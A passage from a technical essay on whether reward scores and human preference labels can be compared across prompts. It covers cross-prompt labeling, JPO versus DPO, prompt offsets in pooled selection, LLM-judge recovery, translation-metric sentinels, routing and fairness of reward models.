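| Anthropic-Helpful | Cross-prompt | 68.8% | 71% |

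The human figures for cross-prompt comparisons average 65.4%, although the paper's text gives 68%. If the 2,000 comparisons were spread evenly over the four rows, the 7-point drop on TL;DR would be a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The 1.3-point drop on Anthropic-Helpful would be well within the margin of error.

Judgments are far from perfectly consistent even when both responses answer the same prompt. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 prompts. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their own comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 cases. They chose it again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". Compared with these figures, 62% agreement between different people is low but not hopeless.

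The drop in agreement on TL;DR is a problem for the theorem in favor of cross-prompt labels, which predicts that they are at least as accurate as within-prompt ones. If there are no ties and annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every pair, two annotators who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 69% then implies that each is right 81% of the time, and agreement of 62% implies 74%. Either the within-prompt pairs in TL;DR were unusually easy, or people find cross-prompt comparisons harder even when the gap in reward is the same.

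The amount of reading is a simpler explanation for that extra difficulty than the economists' models, which attribute it to differences between the things compared. To compare summaries of two Reddit posts, an annotator has to read and remember both posts, whereas the second prompt in a chat dataset may be only a sentence long. The economists' models would instead suggest a larger drop on Anthropic-Helpful, where the prompts vary widely, than on TL;DR, where they all ask for the same kind of task.

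### When agreement hides a shared mistake

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong. If people tend to favor good answers to easy questions over equally good answers to hard ones, they will agree more often, but answers to easy prompts will get higher scores than they should.

Exam researchers have looked for this bias because they sometimes need to compare pupils who sat different tests. In *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), researchers at Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had examiners compare scripts from two test booklets while allowing for any difference in difficulty. The researchers already had reliable statistical estimates of the booklets' difficulty, because each booklet shared questions with others in a national test and was taken by more than 800 pupils a year. Across 17 exercises in mathematics and English, the examiners'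 judgments largely matched these estimates.

This is encouraging evidence that people can judge work relative to the question it answers. However, the judges were experienced examiners who already knew the tests, and the booklets were nearly equal in difficulty. The largest difference in mathematics was about 4% of the marks, and the English booklets did not differ in difficulty. In some earlier studies of exams with an easier and a harder paper, examiners gave pupils who took the harder paper lower grades than statistics predicted. Those studies used grades rather than direct comparisons, and their statistical predictions may have been wrong.

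Image researchers face the same problem of disconnected scales, because viewers usually compare distorted copies of a single photograph. In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) describe a dataset of more than 3,000 images. To put them all on one scale, they had to add 15,000 comparisons, some between different photographs and some with undistorted originals. In one of their video experiments, adding comparisons between different scenes also narrowed the confidence intervals.

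The researchers expected comparisons between different photographs to be noisier, so they asked ten people to make both kinds and estimated the noise separately. They found no evidence of a difference, though a test with ten people could easily miss a moderate one. On average, people took 3.9 seconds over the comparisons the researchers had classed as hard and 3.3 seconds over the others, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

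Viewers in these experiments judge how far each image falls short of a perfect original, and they usually have a good idea of what a perfect image would look like. An annotator can judge "408" similarly, because the question has one correct answer. Poems have no such reference point, so annotators who agree that a poem is good may still disagree about how far it falls short of the best possible one.

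Bansal and colleagues warn that some prompts may be too different to compare. Their example pairs a request for help cooking fried rice, which calls for a helpful answer, with a request for help stealing a neighbor's wifi, which calls for a refusal. If an annotator consistently favors helpful answers over safe ones, or the reverse, the label mostly reflects that priority, even if both responses are exactly what their prompts call for. Bansal and colleagues suggest choosing which pairs to compare based on how similar the prompts are. This would make the judgments easier but leave out many of the comparisons needed to connect very different kinds of prompt.

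### Training on cross-prompt labels

DPO can't use cross-prompt labels as it stands, because the normalizers Z(x) for two different prompts don't cancel. Bansal and colleagues' alternative, *joint preference optimization* (JPO), replaces the probability of a response given its prompt with the probability of the prompt and response together. If (x₁, y₁) beat (x₂, y₂), the loss is the negative logarithm of the logistic function of

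β ln[π(x₁, y₁) / π_ref(x₁, y₁)] − β ln[π(x₂, y₂) / π_ref(x₂, y₂)].

A language model can supply these probabilities because it can predict the words of a prompt as well as those of an answer. Since π(x, y) = π(x) π(y|x), each of the two terms splits into

β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln[π(x) / π_ref(x)].

DPO uses the first part. The second part depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both responses have the same prompt, and JPO becomes DPO.

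Bansal and colleagues describe the prompt term only as a correction factor, but a short derivation shows why it belongs there. Imagine a model that writes both the prompts and the responses, with a KL penalty on the two together. The optimal probabilities are

π*(x, y) = π_ref(x, y) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

with one constant Z for all prompts. Summing over the responses to a prompt gives π*(x) = π_ref(x) Z(x) / Z, and therefore

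β ln[π*(x) / π_ref(x)] = β ln Z(x) − β ln Z.

The prompt term thus equals the missing normalizer, apart from a constant that cancels in every comparison. Dividing π*(x, y) by π*(x) gives the same optimal response policy as ordinary RLHF. In principle, JPO moves prompt offsets into the prompt probabilities, and this does no harm because users write the prompts.

But the data may not determine which part of the score to change. If "408" beats a poem, training can make "408" more likely as an answer or "What is 17 × 24?" more likely as a prompt. With β = 1, making the prompt e times as likely would give a predicted 73% chance of winning without any change to the answers. When each prompt appears with only one response, as in Bansal and colleagues' cross-prompt data, the votes constrain only the sum of the prompt and answer parts. How much the answers improve then depends on how the network generalizes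 from one prompt to another.

### What the gains show

To test JPO, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on example responses, then trained it further with ChatGPT's labels rather than the human ones. ChatGPT also judged the trained models' answers to 500 new prompts against reference answers from the dataset. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three settings for the randomness of the answers. KTO is a training method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each response, so it doesn't require cross-prompt comparisons.

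| Method | Comparisons used | TL;DR | Anthropic-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | Within-prompt | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | None needed | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | Both kinds, about twice as many as DPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| JPO | Half of each kind, same total as DPO | 71.9% | – |
| JPO | Cross-prompt only | 71.7% | – |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on TL;DR and 3.3 on Anthropic-Helpful, but it had about twice as many labels. The extra data seems to explain little of the gain on TL;DR, since JPO still led by 4.2 points there when both methods had the same number of labels. In a separate test on TL;DR, increasing the number of cross-prompt labels from 4,000 to 9,000 changed JPO's win rate by less than a point.

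It is less clear whether the gain came from the content of the cross-prompt judgments. On TL;DR, KTO did almost as well as JPO without using these judgments, which suggests that much of the improvement came from changing the training method. The case for cross-prompt labels is stronger on Anthropic-Helpful, where KTO did no better than DPO. However, Bansal and colleagues did not run an equal-size test on that dataset.

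A further experiment, tested on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, makes the source of the gain even harder to identify. No cross-prompt labels were collected. Instead, the preferred response to one prompt was paired with the rejected response to another, and the preferred one was assumed to win. JPO scored 1.8 points higher than DPO, but this gain can't have come from annotators comparing the two responses. The assumption was also weak, since in the paper's own data, responses preferred for their own prompt won only about 52% of such comparisons.

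Using ChatGPT as both annotator and judge adds another uncertainty, because a model trained on its labels may learn preferences specific to ChatGPT. This doesn't necessarily favor JPO, since DPO had the same advantage. But it means the experiment doesn't test whether people would prefer the answers, or whether noisier human labels would have worked as well.

### Simulated annotators with one scale

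Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt labels on a larger scale, using a reward model in place of the annotators. They generated responses with six base models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers. The prompts came from two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

For each main experiment, the simulated annotator labeled 40,000 pairs of responses, either to the same prompt or to different prompts drawn at random. The probability that it chose the response with the higher reward was the logistic function of the gap between the two rewards, so most of its mistakes were on close pairs. The researchers trained new reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. They then used the reward model that had acted as annotator to measure how much better the picked responses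 were than the base model's usual ones.

Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels made better best-of-500 picks across both datasets and all six base models. Best-of-500 only compares responses to the same prompt, so the models must have become better at comparing responses, not just at predicting which prompts tend to get high scores.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and varied which two they used. In the "similar" condition, they used the two middle-ranked responses. Reward models trained on these within-prompt pairs often barely improved the picks, and switching to cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. In the "diversified" condition, they used the best and worst responses. Cross-prompt comparisons then added little but didn't noticeably hurt.

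Close pairs make poor training data partly because their labels are almost random. At a reward gap of 0.1, the simulated annotator is right only 52% of the time. Comparisons between similar responses also miss some of the features that matter. Suppose all the replies to one prompt are equally rude and all the replies to another are equally polite. Only a cross-prompt vote can then show whether people dislike rudeness, though it could mislead if annotators preferred the polite reply because of its prompt.

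A developer who has no reward model yet can't create either condition, so the practical question is how close ordinary pairs are in reward. Sun and colleagues report that two randomly drawn responses to a prompt had gaps about as small as those in the similar condition, which would make cross-prompt labels widely useful. This is surprising because if the ten rewards followed a Gaussian distribution, as in their theoretical example, a random pair would differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average and the middle pair by only 0.25. Either the rewards were far from Gaussian or the gaps in the two conditions were only roughly similar.

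Shen and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion in simulations where a selection method chose which pairs to label. With all eight selection methods they tried, cross-prompt comparisons usually led to better reward models than within-prompt comparisons for the same number of labels. One advantage was that the methods had more pairs to choose from, since 500 prompts with ten responses each give 22,500 within-prompt pairs but millions of cross-prompt ones. However, Shen and colleagues also used a reward model as the annotator.

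These simulations can't show whether people put all prompt-response pairs on one scale, because the reward model that supplies the comparisons already does. They also leave out any confusion people might have when reading two long prompts. The same reward model grades the results, so the new reward model is trained to copy a single function, and comparisons from anywhere in that function's range can help.

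Human annotators may not share such a function. In Sun and colleagues' Gaussian example, cross-prompt comparison raises the share of correct labels by about five points, while the rough calculation from human agreement on TL;DR gives a fall of about six points. These figures come from different settings, so they can't be subtracted directly, but a loss of that size could remove the benefit. Cross-prompt labels have a better chance of helping on Anthropic-Helpful, where agreement hardly fell.

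Cross-prompt comparisons are most attractive when within-prompt comparisons are hard to get. Bansal and colleagues point out that a developer working in a language with few speakers may have only one response to each prompt, but can still compare responses to different prompts. A developer who can generate several clearly different responses to each prompt has less reason to use cross-prompt labels, especially if the reward model will only choose between responses to the same prompt. To find out whether cross-prompt labels are worth the extra reading, researchers would need to spend the same annotation budget on each kind of human label and have people judge the resulting models.

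## Whether reward scores can be compared between prompts

A developer has two answers to an arithmetic prompt and two poems, and wants to keep the best two of the four as training examples. The first column of numbers in the table shows a reward model's scores. The other columns show the same scores with 3 added to both poems or subtracted from both. The two highest scores in each column are in bold, and the developer would keep those responses.

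| Response | Original reward | Poems +3 | Poems −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "408" | **4** | 4 | **4** |
| "398" | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Good poem | **3** | **6** | 0 |
| Weak poem | 2 | **5** | −1 |

With the original rewards, the developer keeps the better response to each prompt. Adding 3 to the poems' scores makes the developer keep the weak poem instead of "408", and subtracting 3 makes the developer keep a wrong answer instead of the good poem. If people would rate the four responses 4, 1, 3 and 2, the average rating of the two kept responses falls from 3.5 to 2.5 in both cases. All three columns fit votes between responses to the same prompt equally well.

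Training still gives every prompt some offset, a part of the score that all answers to the prompt share, and that offset might happen to correlate with the quality of the answers. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it is useful.

### High agreement and poor choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides less favorable evidence. Landesberg used GPT-5 to judge four answers from Llama models of similar quality to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 rated every answer separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the ratings with reference scores that came with the data.

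Over all the answers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from both sets, leaving only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The correlation fell to 0.27. He also measured *recovery*, the share of the possible gain that a judge captures:

A judge can be measured by the average score of its picks minus the average score of random picks, divided by the average score of the best answers minus the average score of random picks.

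GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

The overall correlation was higher because some prompts got better answers than others from all the models, and the judge could often tell which prompts those were. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's. The overall correlation is therefore roughly

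√(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within,

where r_between is the correlation between the prompt averages and r_within is 0.27. The second term comes to only 0.06, so the other 0.41 reflects agreement about prompts. An imaginary judge who gave all four answers to a prompt their average reference score would have an overall correlation of 0.90, the square root of 0.81, but would do no better than chance at choosing between them.

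Landesberg found the same gap with five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For all five judges, the overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation. The overall correlation ranks the judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation would put GPT-4.1-mini ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. With only five judges, this could be chance, but it suggests that overall correlation can sometimes help choose a judge even when it exaggerates how well that judge will choose answers.

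### Asking for a direct comparison

GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Landesberg therefore asked it to compare two answers directly, in a separate test on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which raised the overall recovery figures.

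In a stricter test, however, direct comparison did worse than separate ratings. The judge compared all six pairs among four answers, and Landesberg picked the answer that did best. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 68.6% with this method and 79.8% with separate ratings. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's was 12.3% and 26.2%, respectively. Forty prompts are probably too few to rely on, because GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main test. Still, direct comparison doesn't reliably improve best-of-four selection.

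Rescaling the scores doesn't improve recovery either. Landesberg fitted an increasing function that brought each judge's ratings closer to the reference scores. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery (−0.3 percentage points), because an increasing function can't reverse the order of two answers.

### Keeping the best of a pool

*Poolwise* tests pooled selection by taking the 30% of responses in a pool that a reward model scores highest and measuring their average quality with separate ratings. The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. This pool has four responses to each of 378 prompts, so 454 of its 1,512 responses are selected.

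The researchers tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The selected sets had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. They therefore achieved between 41% and 56% of the possible gain over random selection.

To find out whether the prompt offsets had helped, the researchers removed them by *reference centering*. For each prompt, they generated 12 more responses with two small language models, scored them with the same reward model and subtracted their average score from the score of every candidate. An offset raises the candidates and the reference responses equally, so it cancels, and the order of the candidates for each prompt stays the same. If the offsets were only noise, this should improve the selection. Instead, the average rating fell for all six models:

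| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selected set replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
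| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two ratings. For the first model, half the set changed and the new responses were 0.66 points worse, which lowers the average by 0.33.

The two Skywork models lost the most, although they learned from pairwise preferences, which leave the offsets undetermined. Centering probably hurt because the reference average contains more than an arbitrary offset. If a question is easy, the reference responses are good too, so subtracting their average removes much of the credit that a good candidate deserves. Consistent with this, centering resulted in 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses, depending on the model, coming from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates.

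The researchers repeated the test with a program that checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit. Centering reduced the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered the selected set's coverage of the important facts for five of the six models and hardly changed it for the sixth.

### Training a reward model on prompt averages

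Centering changes the scores of a finished reward model. The researchers also tested whether training could improve the offsets. They trained reward models to match ratings by minimizing the squared error, which has two parts for each prompt:

average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

Here e is the reward minus the rating for one response, ē is the average of e over the prompt's responses, and r̄ and h̄ are the average reward and rating over those responses. The first part teaches the model how responses to one prompt differ, and the second teaches it the prompt's average.

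The researchers compared three otherwise identical versions of this training. One used the correct averages, another shuffled the averages among prompts, and the third omitted the second part of the error. If people rated the answer "408" a 4 and the answer "398" a 1, a model trained the third way would learn that "408" is 3 points better but not that the two answers average 2.5.

Each arm was trained five times on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested on 1,123 others. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the arm with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those from the arm without averages and 0.111 points higher than those from the shuffled arm. With 0.6 billion parameters, the differences were 0.095 and 0.122 points, respectively. The arm with correct averages selected the highest-rated responses in all five runs at both sizes.

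However, the arm without averages was best at ordering two responses to the same prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, it was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the arm with correct averages. This is the usual test of a reward model, so a developer who used it to choose between these two arms would pick the one that selects worse data.

### What the offsets contain

The offsets of existing reward models also contain errors. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, average human ratings hardly varied between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. Most released models also gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although the human ratings showed no clear difference.

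The researchers tried to keep the useful part of the offsets and discard the rest. In one method, they weighted the reference average and each response's difference from it separately, and fitted the weights to ratings of other prompts. None of the methods clearly improved on the original scores.

It is also unclear whether a higher-rated selection produces a better language model. The researchers filtered a pool by original scores and by centered scores, then trained a policy on each selected set with DPO. The two sets shared a little under half their responses. Both policies beat the untrained model in only 50% to 51% of comparisons, and neither of two AI judges preferred one policy to the other. This test would probably have missed a moderate difference, because when the order of the answers was swapped, the judges gave the same verdict on only 8% to 27% of prompts.

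A high average rating may also be the wrong goal for training data. Pooled selection favors prompts that already get good responses, so it can leave out difficult prompts that a model would learn more from. A developer who wants examples of every kind of task could keep the best response to each prompt, and then the offsets wouldn't matter.

### Why both results can be right

Landesberg and *Poolwise* measured different uses of the same kind of score. Best-of-four selection depends only on how a response's score compares with those of the other responses to the same prompt, while pooled selection also depends on the prompt's average score. A judge that can identify which prompts get good answers but can't rank the answers to any one prompt is useless for best-of-four selection but can be very good at pooled selection.

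A simple model shows roughly how large the difference is. If a judge's scores and the reference scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution, selection captures a share of the possible gain equal to their correlation. For best-of-four, this is the within-prompt correlation, so GPT-5 should capture about 27%. It captured 21.0%, and its many ties could explain the shortfall. For pooled selection, it is the overall correlation, so GPT-5 would capture about 47%. The imaginary judge with access only to the prompt averages would capture 0% in best-of-four and 90% in pooled selection.

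Overall correlation is therefore a poor test of a judge that will choose between answers to the same prompt, but a reasonable test of one that will filter a pool. The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation depends on the data. Landesberg found correlations of 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts on a set of mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts.

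### Translation metrics that never see the translation

Researchers in machine translation have argued about the same choice for years. WMT, an annual conference, runs a contest that ranks automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, by how closely their scores match human ones. The source sentence corresponds to the prompt, each translation to a response and each translation system to a source model. In the early contests, annotators ranked up to five translations of one sentence, so the organizers compared only translations that had been ranked together. Later, annotators scored each translation separately, which allowed the organizers to calculate one correlation over all translations of all sentences, as they did in 2021 and 2023.

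*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) tests this practice with *sentinel metrics*, which lack information that any sensible metric needs. One of them uses only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score, good or bad. The researchers entered it in the 2023 contest for translation from Chinese to English and ranked the metrics in three ways. Metrics whose results don't differ significantly share a rank.

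| Metric | All translations together | Grouped by system | Grouped by source sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the source sentence | 4th | 3rd | 14th (last) |
| Sees only the translation | 3rd | 2nd | 11th |
| GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 | 7th | 9th | 1st |
| XCOMET-Ensemble, trained on human scores | 1st | 1st | 2nd |

Grouping by system means calculating a correlation for each system's translations and averaging the results. It doesn't solve the problem, because each group still mixes sentences of different difficulty. For example, sentences with many names may be harder to translate. A metric that gives lower scores to every translation containing names would then agree with human scores on average, even though names don't indicate which translation of a sentence is better.

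The leading metrics may have learned such shortcuts. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with those of the metric given only the source (0.75) than with human scores (0.65). Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data and methods probably explain part of this resemblance. But XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored a translation of more than 400 characters above 0.9, although annotators considered many of these perfect or nearly perfect.

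The recommendation to group by source sentence is right for choosing the best of several translations. But a publisher deciding which translations need an editor has to compare translations of different sentences, and translations of difficult sentences do contain more errors. A metric that detects difficult sentences is therefore useful to the publisher, though some perfect translations would still go to the editor.

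WMT's 2024 contest included the sentinel metrics as a check. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares four ways of ranking metrics on individual translations. The sentinel metric that uses only the source text ranked 25th under three of these methods and 13th under the fourth.

### One threshold for every prompt

A developer may want a chatbot to withhold any answer that scores below a fixed minimum, whatever the user asked. The same score must then indicate the same quality for every prompt, so it is not enough for the scores to rank the answers to each prompt correctly.

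In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for such uses without any preference pairs. They took real conversations with chatbots and had an AI model classify the user's next message as a rejection, a correction, a sign of engagement or an expression of satisfaction. This gave about 186,000 responses labels from 1 to 4. The reward model predicts the probability that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is the expected label, which is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, a response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6.

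WildReward was tested on 948 responses from other conversations, each with positive or negative user feedback. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen response with positive feedback scores higher than a randomly chosen one with negative feedback. The two responses usually answer different prompts. WildReward did much better than several reward models trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

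WildReward's better result may not come from a better scale. The same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels, while the other models had learned from different kinds of judgment. A model could also do well on this test by learning which requests tend to end in complaints, without evaluating the responses. A sentinel model given only the request would show how much of the result this explains.

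On the HelpSteer pool, WildReward had no clear advantage. *Poolwise* reports that the set WildReward selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models, and that centering lowered this average by 0.165.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. For five of the six main models in *Poolwise*, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of the HelpSteer pool kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase could reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, but a developer would need ratings from that dataset to know how much.

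### Predicting a reward before the model answers

Reward scores can also help send each request to a suitable model, a practice called *routing*. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tried to predict the average reward that a model's responses to a prompt would get, before the model had written any. For model π and prompt x, this is

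ER_π(x) = E[r(x, Y)], with Y drawn from π(·|x).

The average contains the prompt's offset, so votes on pairs don't identify it. In principle, it could be impossible to predict.

In practice, a very simple method could partly predict a prompt's average reward. The researchers took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instructions, mathematics and code, and had five models answer each one 32 times. For each model, they fitted a linear function from an embedding of the prompt to the average reward of its answers. On new prompts, the function explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average reward with one reward model, and 22% to 45% with two others.

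Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate about two reasons why reward scores might be comparable between prompts. Training data usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may lead a reward model to use a single scale for all of them. Some responses, such as refusals, may also lose under almost any prompt, which gives different prompts a common point of comparison. However, a difference in scores between prompts can be predictable without being meaningful. If a reward model scored every response to a long prompt 2 points lower for no good reason, an embedding that reflected prompt length would still predict the difference.

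Routing doesn't depend on which explanation is right. The router sends prompt x to the model with the highest value of

predicted ER_i(x) − λ c(i),

where c(i) is the cost of model i and λ sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. All the predictions for a prompt include the same offset, so it cancels.

Errors in predicting the offset can cancel as well. The fitting method predicts a sum of two quantities as the sum of their separate predictions. If every model's function uses the same training prompts and settings, the offset adds the same amount to every model's prediction, even when that amount is badly wrong. A developer who adds a new model to the router should reuse the same prompts and must use the same reward model.

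Using one value of λ requires reward differences to be on the same scale across prompts. A reward gap of 1 must justify the same extra cost for a poem as for an arithmetic question, and votes guarantee this only if annotators are equally consistent about both.

For all three reward models, this router gave better combinations of reward and cost than using one model for everything or choosing models at random. For two of them, it also beat a router that knew each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. It did about as well as Zooter, an earlier system that predicts the relative rewards of all the models together. Zooter has to be retrained when a model is added, whereas this router needs only one more linear function.

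The rule picks the model with the highest average reward, which isn't always the one people would prefer more often. In the earlier example, policy D had a higher average than policy C but lost 53% of their comparisons. Hasanaliyev and colleagues show that average reward and preference rate favor the same model when each model's rewards for a prompt stay close to their average.

Average rewards are less reliable when the models answer different prompts, because the offsets then don't cancel. *Poolwise* includes a test in which each of five models answered one of several sets of prompts, chosen at random. Depending on the reward model, the ranking by average reward differed from the ranking on all prompts in 0 to 12 of 20 trials.

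### One response under two prompts

Some questions about fairness require a comparison between prompts. For example, two users may send the same request, except that one mentions being a woman and the other mentions being a man. If the difference is irrelevant to the request, the developer wants both users to get equally good answers, but the rewards for those answers can't be compared directly because they include different offsets.

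In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in one of the Skywork reward models by scoring identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of the person described. The average reward was 0.24 higher for a white person than for a Black person, and also 0.24 higher for a man than for a woman.

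The gap also depended on which prompt the response had been written for. Responses written for the prompt about a man scored 0.38 higher under that prompt than under the prompt about a woman. Responses written for the prompt about a woman also scored higher under the prompt about a man, but by 0.09. The average of these two figures is an offset, which GRPO removes because it compares responses to the same prompt. Half the difference between them, about 0.15, is a bonus for matching the answer to the person described. GRPO doesn't remove this bonus, so training can teach a policy to answer the two users differently.

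The offset could still do harm when a developer pools responses to different prompts and selects among them by score. A developer who filtered training data this way with this reward model would tend to keep more responses to prompts about white people and men, even if the responses were identical.

*Reward symmetrization* gives each response the average of its scores under both prompts. If x is one prompt and x′ is the other, the reward for response y becomes

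½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))],

where τ swaps words such as "she" and "he" so that the response fits the other prompt. Offsets c(x) and c(x′) add ½[c(x) + c(x′)] to every response in the group, and GRPO subtracts this along with the group's average. A response that scores well only under its own prompt loses part of its advantage.

But averaging doesn't require the two scores to be equal. Demir and colleagues point out that a response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats a response that scores 5 under both.

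They therefore also tried adding a penalty for differences between the average rewards of the two users' responses. The offsets again distort a direct comparison of these averages. Suppose the answers to both users are equally good, but the reward model scores everything 2 points higher under the prompt about a man. The averages might then be 5 for the man and 3 for the woman, and the penalty would train the model to give the man worse answers and the woman better ones.

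They solve this by scoring both sets of responses under the woman's prompt, then both under the man's, using τ to adjust the wording. The averages in this example would be 3 and 3 under the first prompt and 5 and 5 under the second, so there would be no penalty. Users can then be compared without a common scale for the two prompts. But this works only when a simple rule can turn a suitable response to one prompt into a suitable response to the other, and no such rule exists for an arithmetic question and a request for a poem.

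In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO raised rewards but made the model treat the two groups less equally. The method that scores both sets under each prompt reached similar rewards, and a panel of three AI judges rated it best for equal treatment. Both this method and reward symmetrization slowed the growth of bias during training, but neither kept it as low as it was before GRPO.

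## Whether one score can represent a model

Prompt offsets cancel in a leaderboard of source models. But a model-level score combines votes on many kinds of prompts, and how an analyst combines them can determine which model ranks first.

### Two averages of the same votes

In the two-model example, A wins 90% of the votes on arithmetic and 40% of the votes on poems. If arithmetic makes up a share p of the prompts, A's overall win rate is

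0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p.

This passes 50% only when arithmetic exceeds 20% of the prompts.

An analyst could instead average the difference in reward between the two models' answers. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for each kind of prompt, a 90% win rate means that A's arithmetic answers are worth ln 9, or about 2.20, more than B's. A 40% win rate means that its poems are worth 0.41 less. A's average lead is therefore

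2.20p − 0.41(1 − p),

which is positive when arithmetic exceeds about 16% of the prompts. The table converts both results into leaderboard points.

| Arithmetic prompts | A's win rate | A's lead from the win rate | A's lead from the average reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | −35 | −25 |
| 18% | 49% | −7 | +11 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | +20 |
| 50% | 65% | +108 | +156 |

When 18% of the prompts are arithmetic, B leads on win rate with 51% of the votes, but A leads on average reward by 0.06. The same votes support both rankings. Policies C and D produced a similar conflict earlier because D's answers varied in quality. Here, the conflict arises because the models' relative strength varies between kinds of prompt.

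The win rate measures how often users would prefer A's answer. The average reward also depends on how lopsided the votes are, so A's large lead in arithmetic counts for more. A buyer may want that, but using the average reward requires two further assumptions.

One assumption is that a reward difference of 1 means the same thing for both kinds of prompt. If annotators were half as consistent about poems, the 40% win rate would correspond to a difference of −0.81 instead of −0.41, and A's average would be 0.27 below B's.

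The other assumption is that A has the same chance of winning on every arithmetic prompt. If A instead wins 82% of the votes on half of them and 98% on the other half, its win rate on arithmetic is still 90%, but its average reward lead there rises from 2.20 to 2.70. When arithmetic makes up 18% of the prompts, A's overall lead rises from 0.06 to 0.15. An analyst who divides the prompts more finely can therefore get a different average from the same votes. The overall win rate depends on neither assumption.

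### Three models in a circle

Win rates become harder to summarize with three models. Suppose a third model, C, joins A and B, and the prompts now include translations. To keep the numbers simple, the better model on each kind of prompt wins every vote:

| Kind of prompt | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A | B | C |
| Poems | B | C | A |
| Translations | C | A | B |

If the three kinds are equally common, A beats B on two-thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two-thirds, and C beats A on two-thirds. The Bradley-Terry fit gave all three models the same score for these win rates. The choice of model still matters, because each kind of prompt has a clear winner. Nobody's preferences are circular, and the circle appears only when an analyst pools the prompts.

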